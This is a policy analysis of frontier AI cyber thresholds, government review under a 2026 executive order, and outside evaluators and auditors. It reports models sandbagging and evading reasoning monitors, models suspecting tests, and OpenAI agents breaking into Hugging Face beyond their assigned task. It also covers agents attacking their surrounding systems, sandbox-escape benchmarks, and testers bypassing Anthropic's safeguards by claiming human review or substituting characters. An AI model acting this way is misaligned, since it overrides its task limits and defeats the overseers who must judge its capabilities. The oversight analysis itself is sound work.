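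The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, just after companies began using Mythos Preview. But the companies had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's real advantage here might be that it wastes less of people's time, since it can often confirm a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

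Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, had told Congress a week earlier that the new models were on trend. He cited the growing number of zero-days that AI agents had found since 2024, and a software engineering test on which researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score would reach 87 per cent by early 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93. This evidence is compatible with Epoch's review, which saw a jump in a skill other than programming or finding flaws. The British figures fit Epoch's view better than Meserole's. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened that to 4.7 months in February. The institute then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend.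 It was unclear whether the trend had changed or the two models were a one-off.

When setting a threshold, the difference between finding zero-days and writing reliable exploits matters more than whether to call the progress a "jump". Models from well before Mythos Preview might have met a threshold based only on finding zero-days, but they might not have met one that required reliable exploits.

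### Which tests still separate strong models

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. Seven months earlier they had been two of the three tests that decided whether a model was High. The results for Astra show where there is still room:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Does it still separate models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: taking apart programs without their source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% | Barely |
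| Irregular's short network attacks | 94% | 100% | No |
| Irregular's short exploitation tasks | 85% | 100% | No |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | It has room, but the two models score alike |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks | 27% | 59% | Yes |
| FrontierCyber: current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Yes |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out of software like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | Yes |

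The tests that still work mostly involve long attacks, or attacks on current products without planted flaws, but they may not keep working. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios in February, Mythos Preview averaged 29.2 per cent, and its successor, Mythos 5, reached 36.7 per cent in June. Astra has now solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

FrontierCyber should last longer, as neither OpenAI model solved any of its "Elite" challenges. Its difficulty grades call for caution, though, because Irregular predicted them in advance and they evidently do not always match how hard the challenges are for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges but only 30 per cent of the "Medium" ones.

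Almost every other score rose between February and September, but evasion scores barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53 per cent on Irregular's evasion tasks in February, and Astra scored 52 per cent in September. These models may have a real weakness in avoiding detection. That would be reassuring, because the weakness would matter most against well-monitored networks, which the ranges leave out.

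Anthropic's later models have also improved, though more gradually. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating more on two long experiments than on any of these scores. It gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser in one and of an operating system's core in the other, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release, which it broke in another 12 hours. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours.

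Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its testers had also used Astra to find an exploitable browser flaw, but with the browser's sandbox switched off. Both findings can be right, because Irregular used different targets and worked without access to the public internet, and a model can fail in one test environment but succeed in another that gives it more resources. For a threshold about what a model *can* do, one well-checked success should count for more than many failures.

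### Models that suspect a test

Testers also worry that a model will behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Suspicion alone hardly matters in a capture-the-flag exercise, because the testers have openly set a puzzle. The danger is that the model will sandbag, or deliberately do badly, and its developer will then wrongly place it below a threshold.

There are some signs of sandbagging outside cyber tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, the monitors that read its reasoning did not detect the underperformance. Neither finding shows a model holding back on a cyber test of its own accord, and a model that scores near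 100 per cent has little room to have done so. The flat evasion scores could conceivably reflect some sandbagging, but a limit on ability is the simpler explanation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it is willing to do than for tests of what it can do. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave well only for that reason. Capability tests can therefore measure fairly reliably how well a model hacks, while the developer remains unsure when it would choose to hack.

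### The break-in at Hugging Face

That uncertainty had consequences outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had assigned them to write exploits for known flaws in software that came with the test, and the task did not include attacking an outside company.

Cyber testing is unusually prone to this sort of accident because testers who want to measure a model's full ability switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse, give it hacking tools and tell it to exploit something. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the agents were running without them. Developers therefore need strong containment before they know how capable a model is.

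OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its systems and expanded its monitoring. It kept certain larger runs on hold for longer and restarted one on 28 August. For Astra, which had no part in the break-in, it encrypted stored copies, monitored every use of the model with tools, and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. The monitoring system pages a person who can stop the work. OpenAI also tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout.

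OpenAI then used the incident to build a test, which used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve the problem it had been given. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never tried. That is encouraging, but OpenAI warned that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognise a test.

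Other developers have had related problems. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations.

Tighter containment also makes the tests less realistic. Astra had web access, as a real attacker would, when it broke the browser and the operating system. If developers respond to Hugging Face by cutting every test off from the internet, testing will be safer, but they may underestimate some models and wrongly place them below a threshold.

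## The classified threshold set by the US government

Frontier AI developers publish the wording of their cyber thresholds and many of their test results, but the US government keeps its cyber threshold and the tests for it secret. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government early access to it.

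The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is public. Its section on frontier models, Section 3, is only a few hundred words long, but journalists and lawyers have described it in conflicting ways.

### Who sets the threshold

The Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the tests. The Secretary of War was to act through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security was to act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian systems. They also had to consult White House officials and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the National Institute of Standards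 and Technology (NIST).

The NSA Director makes the final decision, but must first consult the head of CISA, the president's science and technology assistant, and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. None of them has a veto. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. NIST and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI-testing centre, have a say in designing the tests, but the order doesn't require the Director to consult them about the decision. CAISI already has testing agreements with developers.

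The order is less clear about what the Director decides. It assigns the Director "such a determination" just after a sentence about determining the threshold, so read literally, the Director sets the threshold. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported instead that the NSA would determine which AI systems meet it. The Director probably does both, since someone has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else. The NSA could therefore set the threshold after seeing a model's results, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

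The order does not otherwise define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted. It refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. Another law firm's analysis, Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, suggests that the government may be moving away from its earlier compute thresholds.

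### What a developer may do

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for a limited time, with rules to protect the developer's secrets and to guard against theft and misuse by insiders.
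3. Work with the government to choose trusted partners, organisations that get the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline all three. But Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the NSA to run its benchmarks whether or not companies cooperate. This is true of models that are already on sale or free to download, which the NSA can test like anyone else, but it needs the developer's help to test a model before release.

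The government's threshold also has different consequences from a company's. OpenAI has promised safeguards for any model at its High level, but the order requires none for a covered frontier model. The designation makes early access possible, partly to help defenders. Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The water company in the earlier example could therefore use a covered model to look for flaws in its own systems.

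### When the 30 days fall

The government may have access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many accounts instead describe this as 30 days before public release. Breaking Defense wrote of access "for 30 days prior to publication", and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) described access for up to 30 days before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) said that developers have up to 30 days to submit their models, which mistakes the length of the government's access for a company deadline. The Congressional Research Service described the period correctly.

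The difference affects who sees a model first. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to its trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. If the 30 days were instead counted back from the public release, the NSA's access would begin on 2 March, a day after the partners'.

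The order does not set how long the partners' access should last. It also does not cover a developer that wants to skip the partners and release a model publicly. Presumably the 30 days would then end at the public release, but the order does not specify this.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would be within the order's terms. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends.

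Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' analyses. Trump postponed the signing from May and then signed an order with the shorter period. It is unclear who asked for the change, or whether the change caused the delay. The White House wanted to avoid the appearance of heavy regulation. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it denied overseeing AI models, saying that such "government overreach" would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". A short, optional review is more consistent with that position than a long one.

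The Congressional Research Service warned that the 30-day review might be too short to identify a model's risks. It may be long enough for testing, since OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level to concluding that it had. But OpenAI knew its own model well, and government testers would have to learn how to elicit the full capabilities of an unfamiliar one. The review looks less adequate for repairs. If a model finds a serious flaw in an operating system in the second week, the operating system's maker has about two weeks left to write and test a patch, and then millions of customers have to install it. Much of that work would fall in the trusted partners' period, which could last a week or several months.

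### The clause ruling out a licence

Section 3 ends with a provision that it may not be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because doing so would have required an act of Congress and the order does not rely on one.

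On that view, the clause gives up a power the president did not have. It still had political value, since people in Washington had been discussing an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the clause rules out that idea. It also says a mandatory system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which the order creates. Congress could later attach duties to that test instead of creating its own.

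The clause limits only what section 3 can authorise. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one ten days after the signing. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that an export-control directive led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models within 90 minutes. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, critics at the Center for American Progress call the framework "voluntary" in name only.

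### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August 2026, an unnamed White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not describe its contents and told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

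Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework. According to Forlini, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies attended a meeting about it on 4 August. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* counted Google among the companies that would know the framework's contents. But a company can comment on the framework or attend a meeting about it without agreeing to follow it, and there is no public list of companies that have joined.

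*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people who said the framework would focus on leading American products and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The same day, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering including them. Both reports may be accurate, if officials had exempted open models and were reconsidering. The order contains no exemption, so any exemption must come from the framework. An exemption would make coverage depend on how a developer releases a model as well as on what the model can do.

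| | Official documents | Press reports and commentary |
|---|---|---|
| **The framework's text** | Seven pages dated 31 July 2026, which the government refuses to release | Complete by the deadline, though Forlini called the version under discussion a draft |
| **Companies taking part** | None named | Several consulted or briefed, but no list of members |
| **Open-weight models** | No exemption in the order | Exempt, though officials were considering a change |
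| **Foreign developers** | No exemption in the order | A focus on leading US developers |
| **Foreign governments as trusted partners** | Not mentioned in the order | Unclear |
| **Trusted partners** | The government refuses to name them | About 100 organisations with access, according to De Mooy |

The uncertainty about foreign governments' access could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models. If a developer is barred from sharing a covered model with anyone else during the US government's 30 days, the institute might have to wait, unless Washington accepts it as a trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed this as unresolved in mid-October. In August, Axios asked the British government and the European Union about their access. Britain did not reply, and the EU declined to comment.

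### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued four government bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. It accepted that the benchmarks and the threshold could stay classified, but it wanted the framework's text, the terms and names of participants, and the legal basis for the arrangement. In a proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to require the release by the end of September of everything not legally exempt.

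The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, qualified that headline as "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a report by The Information, describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On 30 October, however, the government refused to release any of the records it had found in those categories.

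The refusal came with an index that lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 documents, which total 60 pages:

- the seven-page framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government treats as the record of its legal authority
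- 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September and totalling 46 pages, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release

The dates suggest that officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government also said that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. If these lists are the main source of candidates, a small hospital that has never bought from a leading AI developer may have little chance of selection, even though the order includes such hospitals among the organisations to help.

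The refusal is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. The government claims that releasing the records could gravely damage national security, and it applies the exemption for national security secrets to the framework itself. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified some or all of the text later. The government also relies on an exemption for internal deliberations and presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, had told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved cannot invoke executive privilege.

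Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November, and no official text of the framework appears to have been made public by early December. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release in September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

### What the secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret, because publishing them could make the scores an unreliable measure of what a model can do. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, as Astra's results on ExploitBench showed. A company that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving it just as capable on others.

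Publishing the tests might also help attackers. If the NSA uses unpatched flaws in the tests, publication would reveal those flaws. Even a description of the targets could show which systems the agency knows how to break into.

The case for hiding the threshold itself is weaker. An attacker would gain little from learning that the NSA worries about models that can break out of a hardened browser, since OpenAI has already announced that Astra can. A precise number is more sensitive, because if the threshold were 20 steps of a 32-step attack, a developer might stop testing at 19 or give the model too few tokens to get further.

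Most critics object to hiding the procedure, such as whom a developer should contact, how long a review may last and how officials choose partners. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal, although he accepted there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark. Officials have defended the secrecy by saying that the document is still evolving and that releasing it could harm national security. The first reason is weak, since developers publish their own frameworks and revise them every few months. The national security argument is more convincing for the partners' names, because someone trying to steal an unreleased model could use the list to pick a target.

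### What the secrecy costs

An unpublished threshold is easier to deal with for a company that already has contacts in government. OpenAI can ask the NSA whether its next model is likely to qualify, but a start-up whose model is unusually good at finding security flaws may not know whom to ask or what the answer would commit it to. Stan (2026) makes this argument about the larger developers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

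A customer, such as a bank that builds its fraud detection on a new model, also can't tell whether a review might delay the next version or whether a competitor already has access to it as a trusted partner.

Members of Congress need to know the rules to decide whether to replace them with a law. The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress consider whether voluntary cooperation was enough. Officials can brief lawmakers privately on classified rules, but Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision not to publish the framework disappointing.

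Secrecy also makes it impossible to check whether officials treat companies evenly. Suppose two developers submit models of about equal ability and the NSA covers only one. That developer spends two months negotiating over partners while its rival sells to everyone. The NSA may have found a real difference in a classified test, or someone may have favoured the rival. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another before. That is not evidence of favouritism here, but even if the NSA had been fair, secrecy would prevent it from proving so.

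Perhaps the largest drawback is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in the tests. Other cyber tests have had many, such as vague descriptions and accidental shortcuts, and some became too easy within months. The NSA's benchmark could develop the same faults, and only a small number of people with security clearances could notice them.

Other government results that might serve as a comparison have also become scarcer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order.

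### A public screen with classified tests behind it

Protect Democracy's request is already a compromise, because it would leave the tests and the threshold secret. De Mooy would go further and have the government publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA Director decides. Developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model.

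De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government published technical limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, so that companies knew when the rules applied to them. It kept its methods of assessing the technology classified. An AI version would have a simple public screen, based on computing power or capabilities, and the NSA would apply its secret tests to the models it flagged.

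The screen might, for example, catch any model that completes The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step cyber range, at least once in ten attempts. It would not have caught any model before Claude Mythos Preview, and the developers of those models would have known that without asking. Mythos Preview would have gone on to the classified tests. Developers would have little reason to train a model to pass the published test, which is the usual worry with such tests, because passing would only lead to a review. A developer could still avoid review by testing its model badly, which is a reason for someone else to run the test.

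The comparison with encryption is limited because a model's hacking ability varies with its tools and how long it can work, whereas a key's length is the same however the product is used and anyone can read it in the specifications. Computing power is more like key length but, as De Mooy acknowledges, is a poor guide to ability. Any screen based on a hacking test would also need frequent updates. Several models might complete The Last Ones within a year, and the NSA would then have to examine all of them or choose a harder test.

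De Mooy also proposes rules for the review itself. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, ranging from full release to restriction, and give written reasons. A developer could appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended.

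The written reasons and appeals would probably do more for fairness than the figures. If the NSA reviews ten models a year from four or five companies, one long review could result from bias, a dangerous model or a slow developer, and the totals would not show which. An appeal body with security clearances could examine the test results themselves. It would have to be independent of the NSA, and De Mooy does not say which authority should hear appeals.

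De Mooy recognises that even a well-designed review of individual models would miss part of the danger. Hacking ability increasingly comes from many agents working together with tools, and Astra had up to 64 helper agents when it broke into a browser. The order directs the NSA to assess "AI models". If the agency tests one copy of a model working alone, it could place the model below a threshold it would cross with 64 helpers.

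## Who checks: government testers, outside evaluators and auditors

A developer that tests its own model also decides what the results mean, and it has a commercial interest in finding that the model is below a threshold. Outsiders can check that finding in several ways, but none of them can stop a release. Government testers examine the model themselves, often before release. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months and can also study how it trains and monitors its models. Six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors to check whether their controls work as intended.

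### Government testers

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies, although SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American lab now took part.

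Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from other agencies may take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST did not break down the total, so it is unclear how many tested hacking ability or took place early enough to affect a release.

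Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because they can learn very little about its abilities from a refusal. A model that refuses to write an exploit for a water company's login page may be unable to write one, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. A criminal who gets around the refusals could use any ability the model has, so testers need to measure that ability first. They can then test the normal version to see how well its safeguards hold.

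CAISI's testers found that they could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. The company chose to make these fixes, and NIST describes the agreements as encouraging "voluntary product improvements". The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence how and when models came out.

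Taxpayers fund CAISI, so it doesn't need developers' money. But its right to test comes from agreements with the developers, and it lacks permanent legal standing. A reported pause in its public reports also limits what the public learns from its work.

Its staff can have ties to the companies too. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the institute under President Biden, later joined Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). In 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up Anthropic shares to become CAISI's director. White House officials, who were in a dispute with Anthropic, forced Burns out after four days because of those ties. These ties are hard to avoid because many of the people who know how to test these models learned to do it at the companies that build them.

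Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements, including an agreement that Microsoft announced alongside its American one. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with both governments' institutes, and that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and final release candidates. The British institute cannot block a release either, but it has published detailed results for named models, including how many steps of a simulated attack each one completed. Outsiders can compare those figures with the developer's own, which they cannot do with a classified test.

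### Evaluators inside the companies

Private outside laboratories have tested models before release for several years. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered offensive hacking, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers usually received a copy of the model and applied their own methods.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model can do damage while only its developer is using it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which no one can learn by testing a copy of the model. When a company tests whether a model has reached a threshold, an evaluator inside the company could find out whether staff used the strongest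 version of the model, gave it enough time, and counted all the results, while an evaluator with access only to the model would have to rely on the company's account.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving the non-profit evaluator METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication.

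METR soon used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic about a threshold for automated AI research rather than hacking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without METR, the public would have had only the company's assessment. But METR could not make Anthropic change that assessment, and a finding of "plausible" leaves the company plenty of room to disagree.

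Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic's, because METR does not sell AI models.

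OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement on 16 November. Its four embedded assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
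- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, is helping to monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four is assigned to check whether a model has reached OpenAI's High or Critical level for cyber. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as focusing the first assessments on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. This is a sensible priority after Hugging Face, but it means the closest outside scrutiny of OpenAI does not cover whether a model has reached a cyber threshold, so other outside tests, such as Irregular's, have to check that.

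*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds a serious fault. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

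Apollo Research is restricted in what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. For example, if an engineer mentioned that OpenAI stopped a test before the model had used all its attempts, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, such as from the test logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. This process protects OpenAI from having office gossip published. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. This requirement might well discourage employees from reporting embarrassing information.

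The terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allow OpenAI to request delays to publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes an unpatched flaw, but a long one could let a release go ahead before anyone outside knew of an objection.

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the White House accord but not Altman's promise.

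### What the accord's auditors would do

Each of the accord's six signers is due to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan reported that none has set a date for the auditor to finish.

It is unclear whether this has to be a new person. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as working with "auditors or evaluators", while the deadlines published in December refer only to an auditor. If evaluators count, Anthropic and OpenAI had arguably met the deadline before it was set. METR used to resist being called an auditor. An earlier note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

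An evaluator investigates an open question, such as whether a model can break into a hardened network, and reports what it finds. An auditor needs a standard to compare the company's actions with. Financial auditors can call accounts misleading because detailed accounting rules exist. The accord has no comparable rules, so an auditor can compare a company's controls only with the company's own aims for them.

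*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is especially immature. Cyber testing is further along, because a model's attempt to get through a simulated network has a clear pass or fail result.

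An auditor could also do useful work before the science is settled. If a company reports that a model stayed below its cyber threshold, an auditor could spend a few weeks checking the company's records, which should show whether staff ran every test the framework requires, tested the version they planned to release, and chose the pass mark before seeing the results. It is much harder to judge whether the tests were difficult enough, and two honest auditors might disagree. A company might also publicise a clean report on its records as if it were a finding that the model is safe.

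Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard should make it easier to compare how much access different evaluators had, but it does not define an acceptable level of risk.

### The checks compared

| | Government testers | Embedded evaluators | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | METR at Anthropic; Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Each company chooses |
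| **Access** | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Models and internal records, and in some cases staff, within limits the company sets | Not specified |
| **Who pays** | Taxpayers | Varies: Transluce takes no payment, while Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture | Not specified, but presumably the company |
| **What the public sees** | Detailed results from Britain; CAISI's public reports reportedly paused | Reports, after the company's redactions | No duty to publish |
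| **After a bad result** | The developer decides whether to fix the problem | The evaluator can publish its view, and Transluce can also go to a board committee | A board committee is to ensure that the company fixes it |
| **Is there a standard?** | Government tests, some of them classified | For describing working conditions, not for safety | None |

### When the company chooses its auditor

If a company can choose and pay its own auditor, auditors have a reason to be lenient. One firm might offer a four-month audit in which it attacks the model itself, while another offers to read the company's documents in two weeks. Both would satisfy the accord, but the second costs less and is less likely to find problems. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, argues that auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

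Anthropic has acknowledged the problem but also contributes to it. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture, a consultancy that earns money by helping businesses use AI, to embed evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

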